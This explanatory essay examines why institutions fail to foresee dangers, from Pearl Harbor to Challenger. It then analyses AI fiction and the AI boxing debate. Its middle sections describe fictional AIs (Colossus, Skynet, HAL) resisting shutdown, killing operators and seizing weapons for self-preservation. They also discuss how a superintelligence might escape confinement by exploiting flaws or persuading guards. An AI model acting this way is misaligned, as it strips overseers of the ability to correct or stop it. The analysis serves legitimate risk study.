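# Why AI developers and military planners fail to foresee dangers, in fiction and in practice

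## What it means for an institution to fail to foresee a danger

In the blind-surprise trope, the makers of a powerful system run into a danger they never considered. Typically, a government gives a computer control of its weapons, the computer turns against the government, and the designers are astonished. Do real institutions, such as armies, space agencies and AI companies, fail in the same way?

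Often somebody had already considered the danger. Investigators of the Three Mile Island reactor accident, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the attacks of 11 September 2001 all found people who had described at least part of the danger beforehand. Explaining what went wrong in such cases requires a few terms from engineering.

### Hazards, failure modes and risk analysis

A *hazard* is a condition or behaviour of a system that could lead to serious harm. In a household hot-water tank, the hazard is water under pressure, heated past its normal boiling point. If the steel splits, the water flashes into steam and the tank can go through the roof. A *failure mode* is a particular way a system can go wrong. The thermostat can stick in the "on" position, or limescale can jam the relief valve, which lets water escape when the pressure gets too high. Either failure alone may hurt nobody,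 but the two together can burst the tank.

Before the manufacturer sells the tank, its engineers carry out a *pre-deployment risk analysis*. They list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad each item is, and choose safeguards, such as a second heat cut-out or a yearly test of the valve. (In their published safety frameworks, AI companies try to do the same for AI models.) The list is the weak point, because a failure mode that nobody writes down gets no estimate and no safeguard.

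### Four ways of being unprepared

Suppose a water tank bursts because limescale jammed the valve. The manufacturer could have been unprepared in four ways. *Not imagined* means that nobody had described the danger. *Dismissed* means that an engineer described it, but the manufacturer thought it too unlikely to matter. *Not acted on* means that the manufacturer received warnings, such as letters from plumbers about jammed valves, and did nothing. *Accepted* means that the manufacturer knew about the danger, worked out what a better valve would cost, and sold the tank anyway.

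These failures need different remedies. A firm that never imagined the problem needs more people, and different people, looking for failure modes. One that dismissed the problem needs a better estimate, or at least someone to ask what the low estimate is based on. Where the letters changed nothing, the people who knew about the problem were not the people who could stop production, so it would help to make one person responsible for answering each warning. None of these remedies would help with a firm that accepted the risk, because the dispute there is about who gets to decide and whether the householders know about the risk.

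Real cases seldom fit one label neatly, because an engineer can be certain of a danger that the engineer's manager considers unlikely and the director has never heard of.

### Pearl Harbor and the unfamiliar

On 27 November 1941, ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Navy Department sent commanders a message and told them to treat it as a war warning. The text in OLLI at George Mason University's *Pearl Harbor Warnings* names the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as targets, but does not mention Hawaii.

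In *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) reconstructed the intelligence as officials saw it before the attack. The United States could read top-secret Japanese codes and usually predict Japan's moves. But the relevant intelligence was scattered among several agencies. Security rules kept some of it from the people who needed it, and officials missed some of it among signals that pointed to a Japanese advance south or into Siberia.

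The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the book's foreword, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces at length. In Schelling's view the government was thoroughly alert and "just expected wrong". Planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A move they have not thought through seems odd to them, so they rate it unlikely, and because they rate it unlikely they never think it through. They do this without looking at evidence about how likely the move is. Schelling thought the attack was not even much of a long shot, because once Japan had decided on war with the United States, itself a gamble, a strike on the fleet was hardly reckless.

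This account covers only the dangers that planners dismiss, but Schelling's idea of surprise is wider. It also includes the alarm that somebody disconnected because it went off so often, and the job that everyone assumes somebody else is doing. The foreword doesn't offer a way to pick out the strange contingencies that deserve attention. Planners need one because their time is limited and most things that look far-fetched really are improbable.

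### "Failure of imagination"

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its 2004 report, sorted the US government's failures under imagination, policy, capabilities and management. "Failure of imagination" has since become the stock phrase for failing to prepare for a danger because nobody with responsibility had seriously pictured it. The chapter's own evidence fits the phrase rather badly, since the commissioners wrote of a suicide hijacking that "the possibility was imaginable, and imagined".

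An institution can fail to foresee a danger even after its staff have imagined it, because they dismiss it as unlikely or unrealistic. In August 1999 the security intelligence office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a suicide operation among the ways Osama bin Laden's network might hijack an aircraft. The analysts judged it unlikely because they thought hijackers would want to bargain for the release of prisoners, which a suicide hijacking would not allow. Military planners at the North American Aerospace Defense Command rejected a proposed exercise scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. They considered it too unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

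In other cases the problem was inaction. In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Clarke credited his worry about aircraft more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings. Pentagon officials said they could scramble fighters but had no mechanism for getting rules of engagement from the president, and the exercise ended with the problem unsolved. In August 2001 the director of central intelligence received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", about the arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious student at a Minnesota flight school. Nobody had put flight training on a list of signs to watch for, and the news had no effect on the warning system.

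The 9/11 Commission wanted a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". Intelligence agencies had developed such a method in the decades after Pearl Harbor. It involved thinking through how an enemy might attack, identifying the signs that would come first, collecting intelligence on those signs, and preparing defences against the worst possibilities. The Commission found that, outside the study of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the agencies had not regularly applied this method to al-Qaeda. Individual officials had imagined many dangers, so the failure of imagination was mostly the lack of a routine.

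### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that no routine will be enough for some systems, because certain accidents grow out of the system's design. Several failures, perhaps all of them small, combine in a way that the designers did not anticipate and the operators cannot understand while it is happening. *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry on the theory, names two conditions for such accidents. The system has complex interactions, so its parts affect one another in unexpected ways, and tight coupling, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. These accidents are "normal" in the sense that they are built into the system, though they can still be rare.

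At Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open in March 1979 and cooling water escaped. An indicator in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Pressure was falling in the reactor core but rising in the pressurizer, a connected vessel that the operators had learned never to overfill. They cut back the emergency cooling water to protect the pressurizer, and over half the core melted. The plant could easily have handled any one of these failures if it had happened alone.

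Perrow calls accidents of this kind unforeseeable, but the same article describes warnings that came before this one. Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had described almost this exact sequence in a report that reached Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, eleven months before the accident. The firm took nine of those months to reply that it had already considered these matters. In September 1977, the same type of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had responded in the same way. Two of the manufacturer's own engineers, Kelley and Dunn, pressed for a warning to every plant with the equipment, but their memo stalled in the customer service division. When a colleague finally asked the manager responsible about it at a water cooler, the manager said something like "it's okay, no problem", and the colleague could not tell which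 problem he meant.

The President's Commission on the accident saw this as a failure of communication. Perrow disagreed, arguing that the memo had low priority and that this was defensible before the accident. Utilities were sending the regulator some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year. Some of the manufacturer's experts also feared that following the memo's advice would overfill the pressurizer. Their concern had some basis, since the new instructions sent out after the accident proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the experts revised them back towards the old ones.

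The disagreement is about whether a sensible person could have picked out this memo from among the others. If so, Three Mile Island is a plain case of a warning not acted on, and the remedy is better channels. If not, the remedy has to be more drastic. For systems that could kill hundreds at once, the options under normal accident theory are to abandon them, scale them back sharply, or redesign them so that failures cannot spread. The record seems to support each side in part. Michelson's report shows that an engineer could foresee the sequence, but not that the manufacturer could have known to rank it above everything else.

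Perrow also explains why it is hard to document that an institution knowingly accepted a danger. Owners who admit to a "calculated risk" invite liability, so they prefer to call an accident a freak event or a one-off fault. Occasionally the calculation does become public, as in 1973, when the US Atomic Energy Commission ruled that existing reactors, and those it would license over the next four years, did not need a backup emergency shutdown system because fitting one would cost too much.

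### Normalisation of deviance

By the standard of *Accidents, Normal*, the Challenger disaster resulted from large, avoidable mistakes and was not a normal accident. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the sociologist Diane Vaughan at first suspected misconduct. She was looking for an example of it in an organisation, and the official report appeared to describe managers who knew about a flaw and flew anyway. Documents in the National Archives changed her mind by showing that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and had consistently followed it.

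The flaw was in the O-rings, rubber seals that keep hot gas from escaping between the segments of the booster rockets. Engineers could examine them only after a flight. When they found a problem they fixed it, at one stage by adding heat-resistant putty. As the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan named this process, in which departures from a safety norm gradually become ordinary practice, the *normalisation of deviance*.

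In the hours before the space shuttle Challenger launched on 28 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. They did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, and their own managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The shuttle lifted off at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, concluded that this was a disastrous mistake and not misconduct. In the terms used here, NASA had accepted the danger, but through a run of small technical judgements, each reasonable in the light of the one before. There was no meeting at which anybody agreed to risk a crew. That makes the pattern hard to notice from inside, and after the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, following damage from a piece of foam insulation, a woman at a NASA lunch told Vaughan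 in tears, "I can't believe we did this again." (Lynn Eden, who studied nuclear war planners, puts more weight on what an organisation has equipped itself to know.)

### Hindsight bias

Wohlstetter, Perrow and Vaughan all knew how the events they wrote about had turned out, and so do their readers. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff set out to measure how such knowledge affects judgement, and in *Hindsight bias* he names Wohlstetter's book as a strong influence.

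In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff had students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He divided the students at random into five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one, so three of these groups received a false ending. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

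| Outcome of the war | Mean estimate, students given no outcome | Mean estimate, students told this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The students rated the ending they received as more likely than the uninformed group did. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the passages, and the estimate rose in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also changed which facts the students thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to the remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses.

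In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. The average gap shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points. In a third, students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and the gap was 8.7 points. This task is close to what an accident investigator does.

Later attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found a clear average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication atlas entry, lists a second failure, by Pinto in 2024. Pinto's null result is worded almost exactly like Seda's and comes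 from a study that also looked at depressive symptoms, so the two may well share a sample. The size of the effect in this task is therefore uncertain. The bias itself has much wider support. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, cites findings from a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct past perspectives might help.

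Anyone who wants to judge a past failure should start from what people wrote down beforehand: who described the danger, in what words, to whom, and what reason the recipients gave for their response. Later recollection is a poor substitute. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague had students estimate the chances of various outcomes. Months later, for events they believed had happened, the students remembered giving higher odds than they actually had.

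Even a dated warning has to be judged alongside the other reports an institution received at the time. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that a warning of suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports, probably hundreds of thousands. The absence of a written warning also proves little, since people voice worries they never write down. The FAA's 1999 paper is about as good as such evidence gets, because the analysts recorded both the scenario and their reason for ranking it last, so a reader can dispute that reason.

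## How Colossus and The Terminator show planners surprised by their machines

Film characters tend to state their assumptions aloud so the audience can follow the plot. That makes it fairly easy to see which of a fictional planner's assumptions fails, when the planner finds out, and why it is too late by then.

### Colossus

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), directed by Joseph Sargent and based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, the President of the United States announces that a supercomputer called Colossus now controls the country's nuclear weapons. Sci-Fi Film Fiesta (2020), a film blog, transcribes much of the speech. Colossus will decide by itself whether an attack is coming and which weapons to use in reply. The President considers this safe because the machine has no emotions, so it can't attack in anger, and because it "cannot act at all so long as there is no threat". Charles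 Forbin, its designer, adds that it can't initiate new thought and that no human can touch it. It sits inside the Rocky Mountains, with its own reactor and a radioactive moat.

The President is right that Colossus has no emotions. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Colossus, the Forbin Project* contrasts the emotionless Colossus with HAL, the neurotic computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But a machine without emotions can still fail in other ways. Forbin wrongly assumes that Colossus will never start anything on its own.

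Signs of trouble appear at once, and each time somebody has a reason to carry on. Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, which the CIA had missed. Forbin remarks that Colossus may be "built better than we thought". Colossus then orders its operators to connect it to Guardian. Nobody programmed it to give orders, and Forbin at first suspects a staff prank. He tells it not to repeat the request, and after half an hour of silence the staff conclude that they are still in charge. The President's advisers then hear that its computing power has grown about two-hundredfold and that its imitation of human learning is not working as expected. They assume this won't matter so long as the machine sticks to its own problems. The President grants the connection because he wants to learn about the Soviet machine.

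The two computers go from multiplication tables to calculus in under an hour and start communicating in a language no human can read. When the American and Soviet leaders cut the link, Colossus replies "Action will be taken", and each machine launches a missile. The leaders restore the link, too late to save a Soviet oil complex and a nearby town. From then on everyone understands the danger but can't stop it. Forbin's colleagues try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program, and it has those responsible shot. The two governments secretly start to disarm the missiles, but Colossus has been watching and sets off two warheads as a lesson.

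An off switch would have let people stop Colossus, but its designers chose not to include one, as the AI researcher Pynadath (2007) pointed out in the humorous series *Evil AI @ The Movies*. HAL, which was built for space exploration, had a mechanism that let an astronaut shut down its higher functions. Colossus was built for the military. When its designers assessed the risks, they considered only the danger from other people, presumably the Soviets, so they made the machine impenetrable to human intervention.

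In the novel Colossus, Forbin has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the President dismisses them. Kirkus Reviews noted that the professor's "nightmarish apprehensions" prove only too true. The film, which is one of the best examples of the trope in which planners don't see the danger coming, keeps little of this.

### Skynet

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains in a few lines of dialogue that the military had connected its new defence computers to everything and trusted them to run it all. The system, Skynet, then saw all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. Its owners had assumed that it would keep telling friend from enemy as they did, and they had no time to notice that it had stopped.

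In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet's maker, Cyberdyne Systems, first supplies computers that fly stealth bombers without crews, and the bombers perform perfectly. Congress then funds Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic decisions from people. It learns at an accelerating rate and becomes self-aware in the early hours of 29 August. The operators notice, panic and try to shut it down. Skynet fires missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies in the United States.

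Skynet's operators are better off than Forbin because they have a way to switch their machine off and quickly realise that they need to. But they have no plan for a system that resists, since nobody seems to have asked what Skynet could do while they were switching it off. The bombers' perfect record would not have helped them find out. It showed that Cyberdyne's computers could fly aircraft, much as a run of safe landings showed NASA that the shuttle's seals had held so far, but neither record covered the conditions that later mattered.

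In the same film, a developer receives a warning and acts on it. Miles Dyson is designing the processor that will make Skynet possible. Filmsite's *Terminator 2* describes the scene in which a friendly Terminator cuts the skin from its forearm to show Dyson the metal underneath, then tells him about the war to come. Dyson immediately gives up the project, helps to destroy the laboratory and dies in the attempt. But he hears the warning from a witness who comes from after the disaster, whereas Michelson, the engineer who described the Three Mile Island sequence in advance, had only a report to warn people with.

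### Careless experts

The obvious complaint about these plots is that they require the experts to be fools. Sci-fi interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a review by a critic of interface design, finds almost everything in the film believable once the viewer accepts that such a machine could exist, except that the engineers made it impossible to unplug. The reviewer also finds it strange that Forbin doesn't see any of this coming. A line or two of dialogue would have fixed this, with a colleague asking why the inhibitors raised no alarm and Forbin guessing that the machine had found a way around them.

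A harsher essay on the film, also titled *Colossus*, calls the President "bizarrely complacent" and calls it odd that nobody doubts the wisdom of leaving everything to well-intentioned scientists. On this reading, the film's critique of technology has little effect because its core is so implausible.

Some of these objections have answers. Sci-fi interfaces concedes that deciding who may shut the machine down, and when, is hard. A switch within the President's reach might also be within a Soviet agent's, so a planner who feared only the Soviets could leave it out without being stupid. Making the handover irrevocable on the first day is harder to excuse. Doubters are not entirely missing either, since the designer has doubts in the novel.

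### Fiction as evidence

Even a film with believable experts would not show how real experts behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued this in an essay of 16 October 2007, summarised by MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*. Writers invent and select events to make a story work, so they are not a representative sample of anything. A storyteller has to commit to one chain of events and fill in the details, while a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes or admit to not knowing.

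Films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct. Yudkowsky quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that such a film wouldn't be much fun to watch, although this outcome may be much more probable than heroes beating back an army of robots. Yudkowsky worried mainly that people who borrow a picture of the future from a film stop trying to form their own.

This objection seems unanswerable when Forbin is used as evidence about real engineers, but it has less force against using fiction to find possibilities worth checking. Novelists sometimes think through the unfamiliar contingencies that Schelling says planners neglect. Richard Clarke's debt to Tom Clancy is an example, but it is only one case, and readers remember it because the attacks of 11 September followed. Nobody has counted the officials who looked for the wrong threat because of a thriller.

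*How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives some sign that planners have looked for danger in the wrong place. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the US military, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", the problem of knowing what is in the mind of an AI that controls a machine that can kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if a competitor's "Terminators are able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad".

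Reynolds fears that talk of rivals with Terminators makes faster development seem like the way to stay safe. Such talk also draws attention away from less dramatic uses of AI that already affect who lives and dies, such as sorting intelligence and helping to choose targets. Palantir, a defence technology company, had recently claimed that its software was informing targeting decisions in Ukraine. Reynolds accepts that invented scenarios can help analysts break out of fixed ways of thinking, and doesn't want officials to give up fiction altogether.

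The quotations prove that officials talk this way, but not that the Terminator films changed a decision, as *WarGames* did after President Reagan saw it in 1983. Work's question also changes the story by leaving out the planners' mistake. In the films, the American military loses control of its own computer, while in Work's version the dangerous machines belong to somebody else.

### Does the machine have to be malicious?

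Many people who worry about AI dislike the comparison with *The Terminator* because it makes work on AI risk sound ridiculous. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged that work in this way.

The pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum writer skluug replied that the films' dialogue shows no loathing. In the first film Skynet sees people as a threat, and in the second it fights back when they try to switch it off. The underlying idea, which researchers call *instrumental convergence*, is that systems with very different goals may seek the same means. A machine cannot finish its task after somebody switches it off, so people who can do that are an obstacle, and a powerful enough machine may remove them without feeling anything about them. HAL turns on its crew for this sort of reason, since the astronauts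 discuss shutting it down and HAL thinks this would endanger the mission.

The defence holds for the finished films, but Cameron began with a different motive. His screenplay treatment, *Terminator* (Cameron, 1982), describes the computer as "a third and unexpected player" in the war. It decides to end "the folly that was Man" and create real order on the planet, since humans are obsolete. This motive is much closer to contempt than the self-protection that had replaced it by 1984. Neither explanation in the first two films identifies the task Skynet was trying to complete, so the dialogue supports the claim about self-preservation, but viewers have to supply the goal themselves.

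Colossus says its purpose is to prevent war, and everything it does to people serves that purpose. Sci-fi interfaces lists the steps it takes that fit instrumental convergence: it improves its own reasoning and hardware, seeks control of weapons, and uses murder to control people. The President was right when he gave the assurance that Colossus knows no hate, but its lack of hate did not protect anyone.

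The comparison also has some support within AI safety research. The researcher Paul Christiano had described two ways AI might lead to catastrophe. When a news article presented both as unlike the films, he replied that the second "really is more like Terminator". *Followup on Terminator*, a pseudonymous post, makes the case less confidently than the first post did and admits that commenters raised plenty of valid objections.

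According to the follow-up, Piper preferred a comparison with Philip Morris, the cigarette company. This changes the humans in the story more than the machine. Operators in the films, such as Skynet's, are astonished by a danger they had not imagined, whereas cigarette makers kept selling their product after they knew what it did to their customers.

### Keeping advanced AI in a box

An old debate about AI offers a partial test of whether real developers would ever be as careless as Forbin, because the people in it left written predictions. They were arguing about *boxing*, which means running an advanced AI on a sealed system with no internet access. Much of the argument was about whether a superhuman AI could escape, for instance by finding a technical flaw or persuading a guard to release it, a question that matters only if developers want to contain it.

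The philosopher David Chalmers was for a time hopeful about boxing, which means confining an AI. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) uses its title term for an intelligence explosion, in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. In a 2009 talk on how to get there safely, summarized in dw2's *The leakproof singularity* (2009), Chalmers said that programming such a machine directly would be "really hard", that copying a human brain would not lead beyond human intelligence, and that machine learning was "still hard". He thought the most plausible route was simulated evolution, in which AI would develop inside a virtual world that humans create and monitor. He also thought this route was the safest, provided nothing leaked out.

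He later became much more pessimistic and wrote of a superintelligence in a virtual world that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will". In both versions, humans try to keep the machine confined. One online commenter thought this was the unrealistic part. The commenter argued that people want intelligent machines to help them, which a machine can't do from inside an isolated world, so developers would use test environments but would not keep the machine there for good.

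Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had worked out this line of thought in detail by 2014, in a survey of proposed responses to AI risk. They argued that anyone who kept a person involved in each decision would lose to a competitor who did not. Employers automate work because machines are cheaper, faster or more reliable, and each advance in AI makes this true of more jobs. Trading firms already let algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. Armed forces were moving from weapons that wait for a human order to weapons that a human only supervises.

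Sotala and Yampolskiy applied the same reasoning to an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. Its owners would be tempted to let it act by itself, which would make it far more useful to them but also far more dangerous. They concluded that boxing might have some value but probably not much. They also doubted that governments would step in, partly because nobody could say where ordinary software ends and dangerous general AI begins.

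OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and announced plugins for it in March 2023, including one that let the model browse the web. OpenAI chose to connect the model to the internet and advertised the connection as a feature. AI companies now sell agents built to act online. Developers still use sandboxes for testing (one failed in July 2026, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face), but few isolate their finished products.

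Letting ChatGPT read web pages in 2023 is weaker evidence of carelessness than it may look. The advocates of boxing had in mind a machine far more intelligent than any human, which ChatGPT was not, and web access gave it far less power than control of a nuclear arsenal would have. But the commercial reasons for connecting one model apply just as well to the next, slightly more capable one. A developer can end up connecting a far more capable model this way without ever making a decision that looks reckless. This resembles NASA's gradual acceptance of damaged O-rings more than Forbin's decision to activate Colossus.

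A later post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the boxing debate took place, argued that people concerned with AI safety should have foreseen that AI tools would improve gradually, that companies would connect them to the internet for profit, and that releasing each new model would become a habit before anyone had linked safety tests to the power to stop a release. To the writer's knowledge, nobody had highlighted this possibility. The writer thought the error was to forecast the machines' ability without asking how the rest of the world would change along with it, and considered it inconsistent to imagine general AI arriving before superhuman AI while profit-seeking companies kept it offline. The writer allowed that this criticism might be hindsight bias.

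Sotala answered that something like this had always been among his default scenarios, though without the detail about a culture of releasing models. He quoted the survey at length and pointed to a 2018 book chapter with a diagram that shows escape from a box as only one of several ways for an AI to get loose. He also remembered writing comments that called the boxing argument irrelevant for this reason, but he could not remember on which site. Fischhoff's experiments give reason to distrust such memories, but the survey and the chapter are dated documents that contain the prediction.

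So some people had imagined this outcome, but others could read a prediction and still miss it. Another participant in the discussion had read Christiano's scenarios several times and thought them reasonably likely, but had never worked out how the world of 2021 would turn into the world they described. Sotala's chapter was simply easy to overlook. One reader, who had gone through several of his older works looking for ideas, complained that he had hidden it in chapter 22 of a book. The reader had bought the book when it came out and read a good portion of it, but had never seen the chapter.

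## Three works of fiction that real planners answered

Few officials will read a prediction in chapter 22 of an academic book. Thrillers reach far more people, occasionally including nuclear strategists and presidents. Planners responded directly to a 1958 novel and to films from 1983 and 2025.

### *Red Alert* and *Dr. Strangelove*

In *Red Alert* (1958), the British novelist Peter George, writing as Peter Bryant, imagined an American general who starts a nuclear war without permission. The general commands bombers in the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the US Air Force responsible for nuclear attack. He thinks war with the Soviet Union is inevitable and that his country will fare badly unless it strikes first, so he sends his bombers to attack and keeps the recall code to himself. While officers try to work out the code, the American and Soviet governments bargain, and the president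 offers to let the Soviets destroy Atlantic City if a bomber gets through to a Russian city.

Schelling (1960), the economist whose foreword on Pearl Harbor appeared two years later, was an early admirer of the novel. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he wrote that it "exceeds in thoughtfulness any nonfiction available on how war might start". He compared it with two other novels. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, the trouble begins when Albania bombs Naples, and in Pat Frank's *Alas, Babylon*, a stray American rocket hits a Syrian port. Both books are mainly about the aftermath, so they could be vague about the cause.

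Schelling supposed that George had invented the crucial details of *Red Alert*, so he did not read it as an exposé of SAC. He admired how hard George had made the general's task. (Documents declassified decades later showed that President Eisenhower had given some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, so the real safeguards were looser than the public knew.) Schelling was interested in a gap in the strategists' own work. They had written a great deal about deterring war but almost nothing about the hours in which a war might or might not begin.

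He wrote his article to fill that gap. He argued that an accident cannot start a war by itself, because somebody still has to decide how to respond. Suppose a radar screen shows what could be missiles or a meteor. A leader whose missiles are easy to destroy on the ground has a few minutes to choose between starting a war by mistake and losing the power to retaliate. The leader also knows that the other side faces the same choice and may strike first out of fear, which makes waiting look even worse.

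The safest weapons are therefore those that can survive a surprise attack, such as missiles in submarines, because their owner can wait for better evidence. The enemy, knowing this, can wait too. This can justify measures that look dangerous, such as keeping bombers in the air, which may cause more accidents than keeping them on the ground but makes an accident less likely to lead to war.

Schelling also wanted each side to be able to reassure the other. After an accident, one government could tell the other what had happened and ask it to take no action while both checked. If both had gone on high alert, they would need to stand down together, since whichever did so first would be vulnerable.

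In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the "hotline", a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It does the job Schelling described, but he didn't propose one in his article. He called more loosely for "facilities for quick negotiation" and quoted Secretary of State Christian Herter, who had already suggested exchanging observers and information during a crisis. Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, was publicly campaigning for a direct line in 1960. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, so both governments experienced the problem for themselves. *Red Alert* probably deserves a small share of the credit for the hotline, through its influence on Schelling and his readers.

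*Dr. Strangelove* did not lead to the hotline, which was already working when the film came out in January 1964. Stanley Kubrick had bought the rights to Peter George's novel *Red Alert* and begun adapting it with George as a serious thriller, but the project turned into a black comedy. The film opens with a notice giving the US Air Force's position that its safeguards would prevent the events depicted.

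### *WarGames* and directive NSDD-145

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games breaks into a computer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, starts what he thinks is a game about nuclear war, and nearly causes a real one. President Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Four days later, at a White House meeting with cabinet members and congressmen, he put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen it. Nobody had, so he told them the plot. An excerpt in The Loop's *An oral history of how the movie ‘Wargames’ inspired Ronald Reagan’s cybersecurity* (2020) describes a room of defence experts trying not to smirk.

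The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), whose book *Dark Territory* is the main source for this story, explains their discomfort. Three months earlier Reagan had called on scientists to develop a defence against Soviet missiles, an idea many people thought was nutty, and now he was worrying about a film. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey replied a week later, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

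Fifteen months of memos and studies followed, ending in a classified directive, NSDD-145, titled "National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security" (Modern War Institute at West Point). New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* credits the episode with a significant overhaul of computer security at the Defense Department. The directive gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, a leading part in protecting U.S. computers. That worried Congress, which in 1987 passed a law making another agency responsible for the security of most civilian government systems.

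Vessey could answer within a week because specialists had known about the weakness for years. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the military, had described it in a 1967 paper. In 1970 he chaired a Pentagon panel on the same subject. /Film's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie* says that Ware had been worried for over a decade. So the Defense Department had been warned, and the failure was largely one of not acting on the warnings.

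Ware also seems to have given input on the film's script, according to *Let's play Global Thermonuclear War* (2016), a post on the community site MetaFilter. If so, the president learned from a Hollywood film about a danger that Ware, an engineer, had warned the Pentagon about thirteen years earlier, in 1970, with too little effect. Vessey's answer is then weaker evidence of the screenwriters' imagination than it looks, because they had consulted one of the people who knew about the danger.

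The film's effect on policy is harder to establish than its effect on Reagan. Most retellings are based on Kaplan's account. That summer, a group of Milwaukee teenagers known as the 414s turned out to have broken into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and elsewhere, which would have worried officials even if Reagan had not seen the film. His question could plausibly have started the process, but nobody can say whether a similar directive would have come anyway, perhaps a year or two later.

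Reagan also took up only part of the plot. He asked about the break-in, and NSDD-145 dealt with keeping intruders out. In the film, the boy's game can become dangerous because officers have given a computer control of the missiles, after too many launch crews failed to turn their keys in a drill. That decision resembles the one in *Colossus*.

### *A House of Dynamite* and the interceptors

In Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), an unidentified attacker launches one nuclear missile at Chicago. Soldiers at Fort Greely, Alaska, fire two interceptors at it, and neither stops it. The secretary of defense is furious to learn that $50 billion spent on missile defense has bought what he calls a coin toss.

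The real system works much as it does in the film. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a reference page from a Washington think tank, describes an interceptor as a three-stage rocket that flies into the path of the incoming missile and releases a "kill vehicle". The kill vehicle steers itself into the warhead and destroys it by collision. The United States had 44 interceptors as of 2021, 40 at Fort Greely and four in California.

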